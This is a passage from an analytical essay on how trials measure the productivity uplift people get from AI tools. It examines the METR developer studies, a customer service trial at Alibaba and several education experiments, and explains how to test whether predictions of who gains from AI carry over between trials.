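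A person's response to AI can also change over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but 12% by the second year. Uplift measured in someone's first weeks with an AI may therefore be a poor predictor of their uplift a year later.

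Many within-person trials also have few participants, because each person has to do many tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 scientific papers over 50 sessions, using an AI agent in half of them. Sessions without the agent took 2.11 times as long. The researchers say the sample was too small to seriously investigate whether the effect varied.

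More tasks can't make up for having few people. The variance of the average uplift across n participants is:

(ψ² + 2σ²/k) ÷ n

Extra tasks reduce only the second term. If true uplift has a standard deviation of 10 points across people, a trial with five people can't estimate the average for people in general with a standard error below about 4.5 points, however many tasks they do. Araujo and colleagues show that analysts who treat every repeated comparison as independent leave out most of this uncertainty.

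Having few participants also makes it hard to tell whether uplift varies between them. In the earlier example, the estimates had a variance of 300, of which 200 was noise. With 16 participants, the standard error of that 300 would be about 110, so the trial couldn't show whether the remaining 100 reflected real differences in uplift.

### Software developers with many tasks each

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial of 16 developers and 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned the task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with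 an interval from 2% to 39%.

By chance, the tasks assigned to the AI condition were somewhat harder. The raw difference in average time was 34%, and the estimate fell to 19% partly because of an adjustment for the developers' forecasts of task length. Each developer did only about 15 tasks, so chance imbalances like this would distort estimates for individual developers much more.

Becker and colleagues estimate that AI slowed down 12 of the 16 developers (75%), but this split is not evidence that AI affected them differently. The trial's confidence interval implies that a typical developer's estimate could be off by a factor of about 1.9 in either direction. With errors that large, about 11 of the 16 would have appeared slower and the rest faster even if AI had slowed everyone by exactly 19%.

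One subgroup result depended heavily on a single person. Only one developer had reported more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, the main AI tool in the trial. That developer seemed to be about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that experienced users might benefit. After publication, a second developer said they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. Including that developer moved the group's estimate to roughly zero.

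The developers' forecasts illustrate the difference between discrimination and calibration. AI did not slow them down on tasks for which they had forecast a time saving of at least a third, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank. The forecasts therefore ranked groups of tasks correctly, but on average they were wrong by more than 40 percentage points. This is mainly evidence about which tasks benefit rather than which people, and Becker and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

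METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time to complete tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The estimate for the new developers was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI, so the trial can't estimate that person's uplift.

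METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger. The missing data would also weaken any test of individual predictions. If the people and tasks with the largest gains are missing, uplift varies less among those that remain, so a model has less variation to predict. The trial also can't show whether the model's highest predictions are right.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) fitted a model that shrinks each developer's estimated time saving toward the average. The average saving was 7%, and the largest was 25%. In a separate analysis, AI saved 12% on tasks for which developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the others. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it gave a larger difference, and reported no confidence intervals, so these figures are at most a reason to look for differences in a better trial.

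METR is considering several changes, including running shorter experiments with higher pay and having the researchers choose the tasks. It could also switch to a parallel-group trial by randomizing developers instead of tasks. This would stop developers from holding back tasks for fear of having to do them without AI, but METR expects even more people to refuse to take part.

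## Whether findings about who gains carry over between experiments

In some experiments, AI helps the weakest performers most. In others, the strongest gain more. In still others, such as the one with radiologists, nothing measured beforehand predicts who gains. An employer or risk assessor who wants to apply a finding to new people needs to know why the results differ, and whether a model built on one trial would predict who gains in another.

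### Who gains depends on the outcome

The largest of these experiments took place at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyzed a four-week trial in early 2024 with 5,940 customer service agents, all with less than a year in the job. Alibaba randomly gave 2,895 of them an assistant that suggested what each customer's problem was and how to solve it. On average, access cut the time agents took to identify a problem by 7.9% and raised customer ratings by 0.042 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

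Ni and colleagues then divided the agents into fifths by their average customer rating in the four weeks before the trial. The table shows the estimated effect of access in each fifth.

| Rating before the trial | Time to identify the problem | Length of chat | Customer rating, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −6.4% | −5.7% | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | −10.4% | −1.6% | +0.19 |
| Middle fifth | −10.9% | −2.3% | +0.08 |
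| Fourth fifth | −7.1% | +0.3% | −0.02 |
| Highest fifth | −3.9% | +1.3% | −0.28 |

Agents in the middle gained most in speed at identifying problems. The lowest-rated agents gained most in ratings, and the highest-rated agents got worse. A model that predicts gains in speed would therefore rank the agents differently from one that predicts gains in ratings.

The pattern in ratings may be partly an artifact, even though the predictor was measured before the trial. Agents received about 37 ratings each in those four weeks, and individual ratings vary so much that an average of 37 has a standard error of about 0.3 points. Some agents in the lowest fifth had been unlucky, so their ratings would have risen anyway. Comparing them with control agents from the same fifth would cancel out this regression to the mean, but the statistical model that Ni and colleagues report seems to subtract one common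 trend from all five groups.

The figures support this suspicion. Among agents with the assistant, average ratings rose by 0.80 points in the lowest fifth and fell by 0.16 in the highest, not far from the estimated effects of +0.81 and −0.28. If those effects came from comparisons within each fifth, ratings in the control group did not recover among low-rated agents and rose further among high-rated ones. Luck would instead make low ratings rise and high ratings fall.

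This problem affects the results for speed less, because luck in ratings has less to do with speed. Ni and colleagues also found that customers of the highest-rated agents came back with the same issue slightly more often, which suggests that some of the decline is real. Directly comparing agents with and without the assistant in each fifth, using only ratings from the trial period, would show how much of the decline is real.

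Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, made a cleaner comparison. They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from a fictional boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. About half, chosen at random, could use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Participants reported their education before assignment, and the researchers had already planned to group them by whether they had completed more than half of a postsecondary degree.

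AI access raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations in the lower-education group and by 0.83 in the higher-education group. The gap between the groups fell from 0.55 standard deviations without AI to 0.14 with it. The difference in uplift, 0.41, was significant at the 1% level.

In this trial too, which group appeared to gain more depended on the outcome. AI saved the higher-education group slightly more time (1.5 minutes compared with 1.0), but that difference could easily be chance. Participants then answered questions about the task without AI. Those who had used AI earlier scored higher than those who had not, by 0.17 standard deviations in the lower-education group and 0.07 in the higher-education group, but these two effects were not statistically distinguishable.

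The maximum score may also have limited how much the better educated gained from AI. With AI, 21% of them scored at least 9.75 out of 10, compared with 13% of the lower-education group, so the better educated might have gained more on a harder task.

Even with this clear difference between groups, a model that uses education to predict average uplift correctly would have a c-for-benefit of only about 0.54, if scores have a standard deviation of about 1 within each group.

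### Predictors that appear only when people use AI

Researchers often find that how people use AI is more closely related to their results than anything in their background. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2026), 318 university students studied either Python or game theory in a single session. A randomly chosen two thirds could use GPT-4o while they studied and did an assignment, and everyone then took an exam without AI.

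Yi and colleagues used chat logs to classify how students with AI access had worked on the assignment. Students who tried the problems first, checked the AI's answers or corrected its errors tended to do better on the exam than the control group, but students who copied answers or never used the AI did not.

Higher scores among students who check AI's answers don't show that checking makes AI more useful, because those students might have scored higher without AI too. Suppose AI raises every student's exam score by 10 points. Without it, diligent students would score 70 and the others 50, so a control group with equal numbers of each averages 60. With AI, the diligent students check its answers and score 80, while the others copy its answers and score 60. Compared with the control average, the students who checked appear to gain 20 points and those who copied appear to gain nothing, although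 both groups gained 10.

The control group also contains diligent students, but an analyst can't identify them by how they use AI, because they don't have it. The analyst therefore has no fair comparison group for "people who check answers" and can't form matched pairs. Similarly, an employer deciding whom to give AI doesn't yet know how each person will use it. The behavior also depends on the AI. Yi and colleagues found no students in the Python course who mainly corrected errors, because GPT-4o made almost no errors on those problems.

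The evidence was much weaker for characteristics measured before the lessons. Yi and colleagues divided university rank and prior knowledge into low, medium and high. In Python, the benefit from AI was 1.13 exam points larger for each step up in university rank and 1.05 points larger for each step up in prior knowledge. In game theory, the differences were only 0.13 and 0.03 points. None of the four differences was statistically significant.

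Cruces and colleagues also analyzed chat logs, and their measures of AI use explained about 49% of the variation in scores among participants who used the assistant. This doesn't establish how well the measures explain gains from the assistant, because someone who writes a detailed prompt may also write a good email unaided.

A predictor of this kind would be more useful if researchers could measure it in advance. Anand and Idan (2026) believe they have found one in their working paper, *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*. They had 179 students, mostly engineers, spend three days learning about large language models. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and others could use anything except language models. On the final exam, the ChatGPT group averaged 56% and the comparison group 48%.

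The benefit of ChatGPT was not significantly related to students' grades (p = 0.59) or prior knowledge (p = 0.2). But it was larger for students with more "AI interaction competence" (p < 0.05), meaning skill at writing prompts and at checking and refining the output.

Anand and Idan contradict themselves about how they measured this competence. They first list it among the things students rated in a survey before assignment. Later they write that students did not rate it and that they inferred it from behavior, yet they also refer to competence "at baseline". Competence measured by a survey or test before assignment would be a legitimate predictor, but competence inferred from how students used ChatGPT during the study would have the same flaw as the chat logs.

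The result has other weaknesses. Twenty people dropped out of the comparison group but only nine dropped out of the ChatGPT group, so the people who remained in the two groups may have differed. The exam was about language models, a subject that skilled users of ChatGPT may find easier than law or accounting. The study was also too small to rule out effects of grades and prior knowledge.

### Why a model can fail in the next trial

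These experiments differed in much more than their participants, as the table shows.

| Experiment | AI system | What the control group could use | Predictor | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues | Assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen models | Usual tools, including a library of standard replies | Customer ratings | Before assignment |
| Cruces and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Only the information in the task | Education | Before assignment |
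| Yi and colleagues | GPT-4o | Course materials | University rank and prior knowledge | Before the lessons |
| Yi and colleagues | GPT-4o | Course materials | Way of using AI | During AI use |
| Anand and Idan | Free version of ChatGPT | Textbooks, videos and other people | AI interaction competence | Unclear |

A model is trained only on the kinds of people in its trial. The highest-rated agents at Alibaba were the best of a group of newcomers, so their results are a poor guide to how people with ten years' experience would do. Similarly, the "high education" group in Argentina included people who had not finished their degrees.

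Whether AI helps weaker or stronger performers more can depend on the task. Cruces and colleagues cite a customer support study in which the least skilled agents resolved 30% to 34% more issues per hour with AI, while the most experienced gained little. They also cite an experiment in Kenya in which AI business advice helped entrepreneurs who were already doing well and hurt those who weren't. This may be because a support agent's AI suggests replies to familiar problems, whereas an entrepreneur has to judge which advice suits the business.

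Uplift is measured relative to a comparison condition, so changing that condition can change who gains. Suppose novices gain 20 points from AI when the alternative is working alone. If the control group in the next trial can ask an experienced colleague, novices may gain only 5, even with the same AI and task. Experienced people, who need the colleague less, may gain as much as before.

Guidance can also change who gains. Anand and Idan gave some of the less knowledgeable students in the ChatGPT group a map of topics to study. Their exam scores varied less than those of similar students without the map (a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, compared with 22), and the map seemed to help students with low AI competence most. The evidence for this is weak, with p-values between 0.05 and 0.10, but it suggests that a model of who benefits from ChatGPT alone could mispredict who benefits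 from ChatGPT with guidance.

### When the AI changes

AI systems change faster than researchers can run trials. Experienced people may gain most from an AI that makes frequent mistakes, because they notice the mistakes, while novices may gain most from a newer one that is nearly always right, because they can just follow it. Cruces and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Benzell and Myers in which inequality between workers can rise at some stages of AI progress and fall at others.

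Suppose an analyst builds a model from a trial of an old AI in which novices gained 20 points and experienced people gained 10. The model predicts the same gains for a trial of a new AI with equal numbers of novices and experienced people. The table shows what the checks would find, on average, if the new AI worked in each of three ways. It assumes scores have a standard deviation of 20 points within each group.

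| AI in the new trial | Novices' gain | Experienced people's gain | Average uplift | Calibration slope | C-for-benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 20 | 10 | 15 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Helps everyone 10 points more | 30 | 20 | 25 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Helps experienced people more | 10 | 20 | 15 | −1 | 0.45 |
| Helps both groups almost equally | 16 | 14 | 15 | 0.2 | 0.51 |

If the new AI helps everyone by 10 points more, average uplift rises but c-for-benefit and the calibration slope stay the same. The model still ranks people correctly, so the analyst can fix it by adding 10 points to every prediction. If the people predicted to gain most now gain least, and average uplift is unchanged, c-for-benefit falls below 0.5 and the slope turns negative.

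In the last row, the order is still correct, but the predicted difference of 10 points is five times too large. The slope measures this error directly. C-for-benefit also falls, because smaller differences are harder to detect in noisy data, so an analyst who looked only at c-for-benefit might mistakenly conclude that the order was wrong.

A small trial would detect some of these changes more easily than others. If the order reversed, a trial of 110 participants, with a standard error of about 0.8 for the slope, would have about a 75% chance of showing that the model was wrong (a slope no longer equal to 1), but only about a 25% chance of showing that its order was backwards (a slope below zero).

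### What researchers who run these trials report

Paskov and colleagues held their interviews in July and August 2025. The studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110, and only three had more than 1,000. Six of the studies were about biology or biological risk. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about how developers run their own trials.

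Several interviewees described problems that would prevent a model of who gains from carrying over between experiments. One said that comparisons over time are very difficult because people tested again six months later would be more used to language models. This changes what predictors measure, as well as the average uplift. "Has used AI for a year" may identify unusually skilled people in one trial but include almost everyone in a later one. A year with an early chatbot also teaches different skills from a year with an AI agent.

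Another interviewee distinguished between how well people can use an AI now, which a trial measures, and how well they will use it a few years after its release, which safety decisions often depend on. Researchers also can't rerun a trial on each new model as they would a benchmark, because each run needs new participants.

Findings are also harder to carry over between experiments when control participants use AI. As companies build AI into everyday software, this becomes easier to do, and it becomes less clear what working "without AI" means. Cruces and colleagues estimated that 13% of their control group had probably used outside AI despite instructions not to. The rates were similar in the two education groups (11% and 15%), so this contamination can't explain much of the difference in uplift between them. But if contamination were more uneven in a later trial, it could make the same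 model's predictions look wrong.

Interviewees suggested ways to limit rule-breaking by participants, such as lending them restricted laptops, blocking websites, and letting them admit to breaking the rules afterwards without penalty. They also proposed measuring AI skill during recruitment and giving everyone introductory training. Training makes the groups easier to compare, but it narrows the differences in AI skill that an analyst may want to study.

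### Pooling trials and holding one out

To find out which differences in uplift persist, analysts need data from several trials. Published averages are not enough, because they don't show how each participant's result relates to their baseline characteristics. With participant-level data, analysts can build one model on several trials and test it by internal-external cross-validation:

1. Set one trial aside.
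2. Build the model on all the others.
3. Predict the uplift of each participant in the trial set aside, and calculate c-for-benefit and the calibration slope there.
4. Repeat the process until every trial has had a turn as the test.

The name reflects a compromise, because all the trials belong to one dataset but each test uses people, and often a setting, that were not used to build the model. Ordinary cross-validation would mix participants from every trial into both the building and testing groups, so it could not show whether the model works in a new trial.

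Bouvier, Chaimani and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating individualized treatment effects using an individual participant data meta-analysis*, applied this to four trials of blood pressure drugs with 40,237 patients, of whom 836 died. They used age, sex, blood pressure and creatinine (a measure of kidney function) to predict the drugs' effect on the risk of death. They compared five ways of handling differences between trials. For each, they tried both a single regression with effect modifiers and separate regressions for treated and untreated patients.

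| Type of model | C-for-benefit in held-out trials | Calibration slope in held-out trials |
|---|---|---|
| Single regression | 0.530 | 1.43 to 1.96 |
| Separate regressions | 0.507 to 0.524 | 0.27 to 0.73 |

These figures are medians across the held-out trials, and the ranges cover the five ways of handling differences between trials. Taken at face value, they suggest that the single regressions understated how much patients differed in benefit and the separate regressions overstated it. Using the models' predictions to choose whom to treat was no better than treating everyone.

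Overfitting was probably not the main reason, because the models ranked patients almost as badly in the trials used to build them. The predicted effects were all close to zero, so the true effects may have varied little between patients. Only about 2% of patients died, so even the huge sample provided little information about benefit. Bouvier and colleagues also suggest that the trials may have been too different to combine, even though they had already excluded five others for large differences, especially in patients' ages.

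For all but the simplest method, they adjusted the model to the overall risk of death in the held-out trial before testing it. An analyst of AI trials could similarly adjust for an easier or harder task. Testing this way shows whether the pattern of gains carries over once the analyst has some results from the new trial, but not whether the model would have worked without those results.

Bouvier and colleagues also ran simulations closer in size to AI research, with seven trials of 100, 200 or 400 people each. Models that estimated every effect separately in each trial overfitted when there were nine characteristics. The simplest method, which ignored differences between trials, did about as well as the others, even when some effects varied from trial to trial. This result may not hold for AI trials, where the treatment itself changes.

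Pooling trials can cause aggregation bias, where differences between trials look like differences between people. Suppose an older AI raises everyone's score by 5 points in a trial where 80% of participants are novices. A newer AI raises everyone's score by 15 points in a trial of the same size where 80% are experienced. In the pooled data, novices gain 7 points on average and experienced people gain 13. Experience appears to add 6 points of uplift, although it made no difference in either trial.

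Analysts can avoid this by measuring each characteristic relative to its average in the same trial and adding the trial averages to the model as separate terms. Only differences between people in the same trial then count as effect modification. Bouvier and colleagues found that this adjustment barely changed their simulated results, so they left it out. It seems worth keeping for AI trials, because researchers may well test newer systems on different kinds of people.

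The order of the trials also matters. If an analyst builds the model on trials from 2025 and 2026 and tests it on one from 2024, the test shows whether the model works for an older AI. To find out whether it can predict uplift from the next AI, the analyst has to build it only on earlier trials and test it on later ones.

Small held-out trials will still give noisy scores. With 110 people and numerical outcomes, c-for-benefit has a standard error of about 0.05. Averaging over ten such trials would reduce it to about 0.015, if the model works equally well in all of them. The variation between trials also matters, because an average calibration slope of 1 can hide poor calibration in every trial, as when the true slope is 2 in half the trials and 0 in the rest.

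### What trials would have to record in common

Nobody could pool the four AI experiments above in this way. They have no baseline characteristic that all the researchers measured in the same way, and their outcomes are customer ratings, a graded email and two unrelated exams. A gain of one standard deviation on the email has no equivalent in customer ratings. For pooling to work, researchers would need to agree on a few things before they start:

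- The same baseline questions, which everyone answers before assignment. These would cover education, experience with the task and recent AI use, along with short tests of unaided skill and of skill with AI. Giving the AI test to both arms would show whether competence of the kind Anand and Idan describe really predicts gains.
- At least one shared task with the same time limit and scoring rules. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees proposed libraries of standard tasks that many organizations could contribute to.
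- A precise description of what the control group was allowed to use, and a record of what they did use.
- The exact AI version, its tools and settings, the dates of the trial, and any training participants received. Interviewees also wanted providers to keep a fixed version available until a trial ends.
- Each participant's assignment and results, including whatever is known about those who dropped out.

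If each trial tests a new AI on a new kind of participant, analysts can't tell which of the two changed the uplift, even if the trials keep common records. Researchers could separate the two effects by randomly assigning people in one trial to the old AI, the new AI or neither. If novices gain more than experienced people with one version and less with the other, the difference between the versions must have caused the reversal, unless it arose by chance.

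Researchers would also have to share the data, which is harder when a trial concerns weapons or a company's unreleased model. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed were unlikely to be published, for security or commercial reasons. Their interviewees suggested tiered access, in which approved people see details that the public does not. An analyst could then test a model that predicts who gains on data from restricted trials, and publish only its c-for-benefit and calibration.
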